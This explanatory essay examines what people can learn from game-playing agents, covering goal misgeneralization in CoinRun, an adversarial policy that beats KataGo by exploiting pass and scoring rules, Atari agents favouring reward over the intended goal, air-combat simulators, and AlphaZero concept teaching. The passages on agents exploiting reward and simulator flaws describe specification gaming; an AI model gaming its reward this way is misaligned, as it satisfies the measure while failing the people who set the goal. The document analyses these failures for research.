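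In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect surplus keys before opening the last chest. Nobody could have learned from the training levels that the strategy depended on keys being scarce, because keys were scarce in all of them.

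Training on more varied levels can remove the problem. In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin much more often when researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and also varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level. The agent then handled coins anywhere in the level. This fix works only if someone notices the regularity or happens to vary the right feature.

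### Agents that fail at easier games

If an agent does badly in a harder version of a game, the difficulty may be to blame. Blüml and colleagues mostly avoided this by making Atari games easier, as in the road-crossing game earlier. They produced more than 224 variations of over 33 games by editing each game's memory while it ran. In Frostbite, for example, the player jumps between moving blocks of ice, and one variation lines the blocks up and holds them still. Another shifts the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

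Every type of agent scored lower over the full set of variations, but by different amounts. IMPALA still averaged above expert human level, despite large losses on individual games. Agents that receive a list of objects and choose actions with a decision tree lost only about 20% overall.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the agent's strategy was bad. An agent that crosses the road when it sees a gap may fail after the cars change colour because it no longer recognises them, but its strategy would still be good advice for a person. The agents that receive lists of objects help to distinguish recognition failures from bad strategies. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores sharply. In those games, the failure is more likely to come from what the agent does with the objects than from how it recognises them.

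The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to the agents. Each person played the variation for 15 minutes and could adapt, while the agents had to use what they had learned in the original game. That could account for some of the gap, but it doesn't explain why an agent can no longer cross a road when the traffic has stopped.

A surrogate tree fitted to road crossings in normal traffic could predict the agent's actions in new crossings and still leave out the condition that the traffic must be moving.

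### Winning through the scoring rules

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, attributes new discoveries in games partly to training that rewards any strategy with a high return, even one no human has used before. For the same reason, an agent can get a high return by exploiting a flaw in the simulator or the reward. Such a strategy succeeds by the training measure, unlike the CoinRun agent's strategy, which scored badly once the coin had moved.

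The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo is a well-documented example. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting territory. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which KataGo used in training and in these tests, don't include that step. They count an empty area for a player only if no opposing stone borders it, even if that stone is dead.

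The adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. By human standards, those stones were dead and KataGo was far ahead. KataGo's value estimate also put it far ahead, so it passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game before KataGo had captured the scattered stones. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo scored nothing for the large area because the stones were still there.

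With no search, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games to this trick. In a closer study of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but one more pass would make it lose by about 86. Training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

To confirm that KataGo was losing because it passed, the researchers stopped it from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 evaluation games. This explanation is unusually complete because it identifies the trick, explains why it wins under the rules and shows what happens without it.

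However, the adversary's strategy is worthless as advice about Go, because it depends on how the simulated game treats dead stones. Players who removed them in the usual way would award the game to KataGo. Even under the simulated rules, the novice on the team beat this adversary easily. Those rules were not a programming error, and KataGo had trained under them, so its losses are partly due to a flaw in its own play.

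Rewards can differ from what people want in a similar way. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother has to reach her child, but she also earns points for punching the monkeys that attack her. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the child. An accurate account of their strategy would mislead a player who wanted to save the child, although it would help one who wanted a high score.

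### Tactics from simulated combat

A planner who receives a tactic from a simulated air battle has no test comparable to trying out a Go strategy or moving the coin in a video game. Exercises with real aircraft are expensive and can't reproduce everything that would happen in a war, so the planner can often evaluate the tactic only in the simulator that produced it.

Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) nevertheless expected self-play to produce "new air combat tactics never seen before". Their two-page paper, *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, proposes training an agent in a simulator built for the Brazilian Air Force. It reports no results, so it is not evidence that the agent found any such tactics.

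The design also limits the agent to six existing tactics, so it could discover new timings or combinations but not a new manoeuvre. Its reward comes from an index that estimates the probability of success. If the index is wrong in some situations, the agent may learn to seek those situations out, as the adversary did with the scoring rules.

Dantas and colleagues planned to compare the agent with real pilots, which would be a useful test against opponents that aren't copies of it. But the pilots would fly in the same simulator, so a tactic that worked because of errors in the simulated physics or sensors could beat them too.

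*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) has the narrower stated aim of finding courses of action that succeed within preset simulations. Its agents train in stages of increasing difficulty, partly against a league of opponents. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population may protect agents better than ordinary self-play, so the league could reduce the risk of a blind spot like KataGo's. It would not correct a simulator error that is the same for every opponent.

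Selmonaj and colleagues use a deliberately simple simulator in which all aircraft stay at one altitude and the agents have perfect information. They argue that such a model keeps the fundamental characteristics of air combat and can still provide valuable insights. The simulator may be enough for studying how a group of aircraft coordinates, but it can't be used to test whether a tactic works against an opponent who climbs or hides.

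They also regard the opacity of neural networks as a risk in scientific evaluation, and propose reducing it by splitting decisions between two levels. A commander policy gives each aircraft a general instruction, such as "fight" or "escape", and separate control policies carry it out. An analyst can read the commander's instructions, which is easier than inferring a plan from flight paths. But the instructions do not show why the commander chose them, and each policy is still a neural network.

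The reward breakdowns that Saldiran and colleagues used for air combat have the same limit, because they explain a preference in terms of the simulated rewards. Neither Dantas and colleagues nor Selmonaj and colleagues tried to test a tactic outside a simulator. No published study seems to have done so with a tactic extracted from an air combat agent, although armed forces may have run unpublished tests. For now, any claim that these agents have found better tactics applies only to the simulators.

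### Finding the fault before using the strategy

Explaining an agent's strategy can also be useful because the strategy might be bad. A readable account might reveal that the strategy depends on a coin's position or an opponent's mistake, which a win rate doesn't show. People could then reject the strategy before relying on it.

A few small cases support this argument. Delfosse and colleagues built a readable tree that revealed the reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong. A saliency map led Greydanus and colleagues to the missing penalty in Ms Pac-Man. Bastani and colleagues found the losing start in toy Pong by checking a tree with software. All three games are simple, and the researchers could confirm each fault quickly.

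In the larger cases, researchers saw the agent fail before they did the analysis that helped to explain why. Langosco and colleagues examined the value function after seeing the agent run past the coin, and Wang and colleagues compared activations after the adversary had started winning. Wu's earlier discovery of the ring problem is a partial exception, since he knew of the weakness before the attack, but the published accounts don't credit an explanation method with finding it.

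An explanation can also look reassuring when the strategy is bad, as the saliency maps for Pong did until researchers altered the game. The equivalent test for self-play agents is to train an opponent solely to beat them.

A readable account of an agent's strategy could add the most in combat simulations, because altering the simulator helps only if someone knows which of its assumptions to doubt. A pilot who read that a tactic works because opponents never change altitude would recognise the problem without needing a battle to prove it. This works only if the account includes that condition and the pilot knows enough to object. Nobody appears to have shown yet that explaining an air combat agent's behaviour leads experts to reject an unsound tactic they would otherwise have accepted.

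## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Whether experts can learn from an agent is easier to test in chess than in air combat. Chess programs play by the same rules as people, so their ideas can't depend on errors in a simulator, and the best programs have long been stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their study, described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and its journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is the most direct test so far of whether people can learn something new from a trained agent.

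Schut and colleagues describe machine knowledge as a set M and human knowledge as a set H. Earlier work, such as McGrath and colleagues', looked for concepts that people had already named, so it covered only the overlap between the two sets. Schut and colleagues instead look for M − H, the machine knowledge that humans lack. The standard example of such knowledge is AlphaGo's move 37.

A program can also find moves that people miss simply by calculating more. Schut and colleagues give three possible sources of superhuman play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They count only the second and third as superhuman knowledge, so to show that AlphaZero has it, they need evidence that its moves do not come from calculation alone.

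### Static and dynamic concepts

The study defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means that learning the concept should help a player or program do better at some task, and "unit" means that the concept contains nothing irrelevant. Schut and colleagues represent a concept in AlphaZero's network as a concept vector in which most of the weights are zero.

A static concept is present in a single position, as when a player controls an open file. A dynamic concept shows up over a sequence of positions, because it is a reason for following a particular plan. All the new concepts are dynamic. The researchers used static concepts only to check their method on ideas people had already labelled. According to the chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, these included piece types, openings and features from Stockfish's evaluation.

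### Getting constraints from the search tree

To find new concepts, the researchers first picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. Positions where their choices differ may involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search judged best and compared it with lines it had rated lower or visited less. If AlphaZero chose its line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They therefore looked for the vector v that minimises

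‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j.

Here z⁺ₜ denotes the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ denotes the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after j moves. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the probes of McGrath and colleagues.

When AlphaZero chooses a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. If two lines have similar values and visit counts, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers drop that comparison.

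Suppose a layer has only two activations. After one move, they are (3, 4) in the chosen line and (2, 2) in the rejected line. After two moves, they are (4, 1) and (3, 2). The differences are (1, 2) and (1, −1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as the article prints them, so this example also requires the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each step:

v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1 and v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1.

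The smallest vector that meets the first condition is (0, 0.5), but it gives −0.5 in the second condition. The smallest vector that meets both is (1, 0). The second activation looked important after one move, but only the first is higher in the chosen line at both steps. Each further rejected line can rule out more vectors in the same way.

The real layers are much larger. A chosen line of ten positions and five rejected lines would give at most 50 conditions, and countless vectors with 16,384 weights could satisfy them. The method picks the vector with the smallest total weight, but AlphaZero may not use that vector to choose its moves. The 2023 preprint describes a test in which the researchers amplified a concept vector inside the network, but the main text of the journal article reports no such intervention on the concepts the grandmasters studied. The evidence that these vectors reflect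 AlphaZero's reasons is therefore mostly correlational.

### Teaching another network first

Many of the vectors fit only the position they came from or stand for familiar ideas. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues first tested whether a weaker network could learn from each vector. They searched for other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected line at every step. They call these positions prototypes and use AlphaZero's move in each as the answer.

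The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that had learned chess but apparently not the concept. The researchers chose a version whose top move matched AlphaZero's in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often the two had the same top move on the rest.

In the published results, the student had completed 16,000 steps of AlphaZero's training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on unseen prototypes as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. A second group of students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, also labelled with its moves, and improved much less on the prototypes.

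However, the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes may be good lessons in general, perhaps because they are harder, and only part of the benefit may come from the concept itself. The test also measures only what another copy of the same network can learn through thousands of small weight updates, which is very different from how a person learns from a few examples.

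Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts dropped out at this stage.

### What the novelty score measures

The second filter, for novelty, relied on a comparison of AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild all the activations in a set. For example, two activations that always rise and fall together add only one direction.

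| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, although their input has a slightly lower rank. Schut and colleagues thought this suggested that these two layers might contain concepts missing from human games, so they searched there.

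They then scored each concept vector by how much better the directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it. With uʰ for the directions from human games and uᵃ for those from AlphaZero's, the score is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where the best possible β and γ are chosen for each vector. Take the vector (1, 0) from the example above, and suppose that one direction stands for each set of games. If the human direction is (0, 1), it can't rebuild any of the vector, and the error is 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried.

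This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The article gives only percentages, but at these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

A positive score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. All strong players know that a pawn can promote to a knight instead of a queen, but this rarely happens in their games. If it happened more often in AlphaZero's games, a vector for it could get a positive score. Game records also leave out ideas that players considered and rejected. The score compares activations in AlphaZero's own network, so it measures how AlphaZero represents human games rather than how human players think about them.

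Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex idea is related to a known one, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. They chose a numerical measure to avoid that problem. But it measures how well human games cover a direction in the network, which may not match whether experts know the idea.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

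The participants were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all were current or former holders of a world championship title. The article does not name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones.

In the first phase, the players solved four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the repeats, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions.

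| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight concepts, scored the same on three and got worse on two. The first player accounts for nearly half of the gain. Part of that is probably luck, since someone who scores 0 on one set of puzzles will usually do better on another, but this doesn't explain why all four players' scores rose.

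Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for their own counts. If eight concepts improved, two got worse and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the reported figures. Even this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although each player answered all the puzzles for three or four of them. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall without any teaching, all four players would improve one time in 16.

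The players liked the ideas, calling them "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "something new". They also found the positions difficult, and one said it was "not easy to understand what to do". These comments are useful evidence on whether the ideas are new, because few people are better at recognising a familiar idea. But a player can find a move surprising in one position and already know the idea behind it.

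### The bishop move that costs Black a pawn's protection

In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a natural square in front of the white king's starting position, where the bishop helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further forward, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the grandmaster's square, so White seems to have achieved nothing except to give Black a free pawn move.

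But Black soon castles behind that pawn. After some exchanges in the centre, a black knight moves forward and uncovers an attack on White's queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen with a bishop, and White captures the bishop. White has given up a queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 in total. White still stands better because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

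*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept in this position. Players already know the idea of provoking a weakness. They may consider the bishop move and still reject it because they miss the capture of the knight several moves later, or because they can't tell which of several good ideas matters most. In that case, AlphaZero found the move because it calculates better, and Schut and colleagues don't count computing power as superhuman knowledge.

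This objection is harder to apply to the improvement in the third phase, because two or three hours with AlphaZero's solutions would hardly make a grandmaster much better at calculating in general. But they could make a player spend more time on moves that look pointless at first, which might be enough to find some of the answers.

### Agreement with AlphaZero as the test

The study scored the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, a right move with wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it makes the scores depend partly on the judgement of whoever assessed the reasoning.

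AlphaZero is so much stronger than the grandmasters that agreeing with it will often mean playing better, but not always, because a position can have several good moves. The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, one rated only 75 points below the other. If the puzzles came from similar positions, a grandmaster could choose the weaker version's move, lose almost nothing and get no credit.

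Settling this would require knowing how much worse the players' own moves were, but Schut and colleagues withhold the individual answers for privacy, and AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards, so the study shows at most an improvement on a particular kind of puzzle. The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* goes further, claiming that grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero's.

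### No comparison group for the players

The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the students in the network experiment, who were compared with a group that learned from random positions. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from practice with the format, easier puzzles in the third phase, or a better idea of which moves AlphaZero tends to play.

Schut and colleagues recognise most of these possibilities. They write that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but they consider this less likely with top players, who look for such moves routinely. Yet even a world champion doesn't know in advance what sort of move the puzzles require, and seeing a dozen solutions gives them a good idea. In the bishop puzzle, a player who had learned only to distrust the natural move would have had a better chance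 of finding the answer.

Kramnik may not have been a typical learner either, because he had already studied AlphaZero's games for the earlier work by McGrath and colleagues. The scores are anonymous, so nobody outside the study can tell whether this helped him in the first phase, the third or both.

A small change to the design would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Each player could have solved puzzles for four concepts before and after the teaching phase, but seen AlphaZero's solutions for only two of them. Practice and a general taste for strange moves should help with all four concepts, but if the players had learned the concepts from the solutions, they should have improved more on the two they were taught.

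Giving all four players the same concepts would also have made the results easier to interpret. When one player failed to improve on a concept, the concept may be unteachable, or the player may have had a bad day. Schut and colleagues preferred to test more concepts because they could not know beforehand which ones people could learn.

### The vector and the players' reading of it

Even if the players learned more than a preference for strange moves, they may not have learned the concept that the vector represents. They saw four examples of each concept, mixed with examples of others, and had to work out for themselves what AlphaZero was doing. A player may have drawn a useful lesson from a single position, or from two positions illustrating different concepts.

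In a second puzzle for the bishop concept, White makes a quiet queen move, and the plan eventually includes sacrificing a pawn directly in front of White's own king to open up the position. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what this has in common with the bishop move. They say the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces, but much of grandmaster chess fits that description. The player who studied this concept went from 0 correct out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

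The researchers also built a graph of how the new concept relates to known ones. The graph links the concept to having more space on the board and to recapturing pieces. These links could help a reader guess what the vector stands for, but they don't provide a rule for when to play the bishop move.

The study measured only whether players found the move. To test whether they had learned the concept itself, one could ask several players who had studied the same examples to sort new positions into those that fit the concept and those that don't. If they sorted the positions as the vector does, that would be good evidence that they had learned it.

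The players may still have benefited, since a grandmaster can turn AlphaZero's examples into a personal rule that helps them win games, though the grandmaster would deserve part of the credit for that rule.

### Limits and later work

Schut and colleagues say that their human study "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. Their method finds only concepts that a sparse, linear vector can represent, and it looks for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may have several. The players also had limited time. The researchers suggest letting players try their preferred moves against AlphaZero in the puzzle positions to see how it would respond.

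*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* cites the preprint as finding that expert models often have superhuman knowledge. Schut and colleagues write more cautiously that their example positions "hint at" such knowledge, though their abstract is more confident.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for dynamic concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. The paper uses one to find features that distinguish the better line of play from the worse one. This method can learn many features together, whereas Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each vector. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), which cites their study, looks for recurring motifs in both games.

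To show that people can learn AlphaZero's concepts, researchers would have to repeat the teaching experiment with more players and a comparison group. Finding more concepts in more games would not show this. Researchers could start without access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles that the grandmasters saw.

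## Whether people have gained new insight from agents

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study spent only a few hours with the program's moves. Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs since 2017, and records of their games go back much further, so researchers can compare their play before and after that year.

People can learn from an agent by copying its moves, by working out the reasons for those moves themselves, or by having someone else explain them. A player who has only copied an opening may not know how to respond when the opponent does something unexpected, while one who knows the reasons can adapt. All three can improve a person's play, but only improvement that comes from the explanations is evidence that explaining agents helps people.

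### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was its 37th in the second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, which by conventional teaching gave Lee too much territory along the side. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that the commentators almost unanimously thought no human would play there. AlphaGo's engineers estimated the chance of a person doing so at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. Lee said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

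The estimate measures how rare the move was, but not whether players learned anything from it. To learn from it, they would have to recognise other positions that call for a similar move. A lasting change in how professionals play would be better evidence of learning.

### Professional Go before and after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for such a change in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo score every one. Their Decision Quality Index is

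DQI = 100 − (w* − w),

where w is the player's percentage chance of winning after the move, as KataGo estimates it, and w* is the chance after the move KataGo prefers. If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance and the player's move gives 49%, the score is 97.

A game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move at which its sequence of moves so far differed from every earlier game in the collection. A game that became new at move 10 therefore scored 50.

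The quality of human Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo won and other superhuman programs came out. Players also began making their first new move earlier in the game, even though that move should come later as the collection of past games grows.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that this may have improved their decisions. Before 2016, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage of a game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, leaving novel moves only about 0.09 points behind. But by this definition each game has just one novel move, or one in every 60 moves, so the extra improvement in novel moves accounts for less than 2% of the overall gain. Trying new ideas may also have improved the moves that followed,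 but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar rise in quality in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before a superhuman program was publicly available, the average move by a professional reduced the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Once one was available, that loss shrank by about 0.76 points, and players chose the program's best move more often. Younger players improved more than older ones. The study's 749,190 moves come to exactly 30 per game, so it too seems to cover only part of each game.

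Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a match, so they must have remembered what they learned. However, Choi and colleagues note that players can learn from the programs whether a choice is good, but not why. The players therefore improved by copying the programs, by reasoning for themselves, or both, and not through explanations of the programs' strategies.

Both studies also score players with a program much like the ones the players train with. Several opening moves are often almost equally good, so players could raise their scores a little just by choosing the moves these programs rate highest. Changes in openings are also not unusual. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) uses more than four centuries of records to relate such changes to how players obtained and shared information.

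### A Go player's objection

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they excluded every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Move quality also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, and in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games are new by move 21.

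In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), a competitive Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale objected that these tests rest on a mistaken idea of what Go players memorise. Players learn joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner or side of the board, and sequences in different areas hardly affect one another early in a game. In one of the critic's own games, the whole-board position was new from move 7, yet through move 36 both players made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Players also know several good alternatives to a program's first choice, and how to answer them.

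This is a convincing reason to think memorisation could explain much of the improvement. The critic goes further and concludes that the programs have had minimal effect on human performance. A 2021 study by Shin and two colleagues had found no improvement after move 60, which is why the later study stopped there. A game lasts about 240 moves, and the critic thinks most of the important decisions come after the opening. On this view, players copy the programs' openings without understanding them well enough to play better later in the game.

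But a better opening is still an improvement, even if the player memorised it. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18. The critic estimates that losing one point of territory early in a game often results in a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points. By that estimate, the better openings are worth very roughly one point on the final score, which is small but can decide a close game.

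The lack of measured improvement after move 60 is also weak evidence that nobody improved in that part of the game. The critic points out that winning chances are a poor measure of mistakes once one side is far ahead. A player with a 10% chance of winning cannot lose another 15 percentage points and may make a serious mistake without changing the estimate much, so the measure could also miss an improvement late in the game.

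A follow-up post, *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026), repeats the criticism. One reader replied that programs may have been most useful to people in the opening. Players may also face harder positions than before. An official of the Korean Go association told the newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보) in March 2026 that fights in the centre had become more common, partly because people cannot follow a program's line of play to the end. If these fights are harder, players could have improved even if their score has not changed. Researchers could look into this by measuring lost territory instead of lost winning chances, since KataGo estimates both.

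### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo. He lost the first. According to Segye Ilbo, in *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크* (2026), he won the second, on 19 July, by 4.5 points after 290 moves. He won the third by 11.5 points.

Shin placed two handicap stones before KataGo's first move. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse values this handicap at about 18 points. KataGo also played with some of its special features for handicap games turned down. Kellin Pelrine had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by using the cyclic attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it.

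The result was still impressive. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. Shin's chances were probably higher, though, because he is much better than the average professional and he faced a different program at a slower pace.

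Nobody knows how a champion from before 2016 would have done under the same conditions. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports that Lee Sedol described himself and Shin as being as different as heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how quickly learning from AI can improve people's ability. Some of that difference may be due to Shin's own talent.

The match also doesn't show how Shin learned to play so well. In the second game, he used a long and complicated corner sequence whose correct moves he had memorised from KataGo, according to Morse. But he could not have memorised all 290 moves, and Morse thinks he calculated better than KataGo throughout the match, although he was worse at judging which outcome to aim for. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that just over 37% of Shin's moves match a program's choice, but he may have worked out even those moves himself.

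### Moves that professionals use but cannot explain

Top players say they don't understand everything they learn from the programs. A magazine article that towforce (2026) quotes in the forum thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reports that this is true even of Shin. Kim, another leading professional, describes learning from AI as "less about rationally thinking through each move, but more about developing a gut feeling". Segye Ilbo reported in March that people can interpret some of the programs' moves but cannot precisely understand many others.

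Ryu Dong-wan, a Go professional who trains about 30 young players, worries that quick answers from a program could stop them thinking for themselves. He told the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문) that players should understand the reasons for a move instead of memorising it (*류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*). One of his trainees, aged 17, said people find it hard to understand AI completely.

Intuition can be real knowledge even when a player can't say, for example, what the positions in which an unusual move works have in common. Researchers could test for such knowledge by asking professionals who have trained with Go programs to predict KataGo's choices in positions unlike those they have studied. If they did better than equally strong players who had not trained with programs, they would have learned something more general than a set of move sequences. However, they might be unable to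 teach it, and nobody could check whether their sense of a position resembled anything in KataGo's network.

When professionals do find a reason, it may be their own and not KataGo's, as with the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves.

### Whether chess players adopted AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero's games also gave chess players a lot to study. In its first published match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a widespread feeling that AlphaZero had understood aspects of chess that people had overlooked. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed its recurring ideas by hand, working from the games. Readers can try these ideas at the board, but an analysis based only on AlphaZero's moves cannot establish why it made them.

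In 2022, González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta examined whether human players had adopted AlphaZero's ideas. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites their work for the statement that professionals changed their style after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish appeared, while Schut and colleagues write only that the work raised "preliminary questions" about adoption.

The cautious wording seems wiser, because a change in style after the games appeared could have other causes. Chess players could also use other programs that were improving at the same time, including Leela, which is similar to AlphaZero. The evidence would be stronger if players took up AlphaZero's particular ideas sooner than other new ones, and if the players who had studied its games adopted those ideas most. Researchers would still have to check whether the ideas helped, since players can adopt a fashionable idea without winning more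 games.

Copying is common in chess. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with a program. Some players now exploit this by choosing a slightly worse move that their opponent is unlikely to have prepared for. Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa won a game that way at the 2024 Candidates Tournament. Jacobs mainly describes preparation with Stockfish, so these habits are not evidence that players have learned from AlphaZero.

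An earlier period in chess offers a better comparison. According to Choi and colleagues, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the fact that players in Western Europe could get chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. They found that weaker players with few chances to train could benefit from practising with the computers. The 12-year gap makes the computers' effect easier to separate from other changes in chess. But these machines were practice partners that played worse than the best humans and did not explain their strategies.

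### Passing on a strategy without an explanation

To find out whether people can learn a machine's strategy and keep it alive, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran an experiment with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link added to or subtracted from their score. The obvious strategy was to take the largest reward available at each step, which could earn at most ten rewards of 200, or 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach links worth 400 each. In the best case, this gave

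3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

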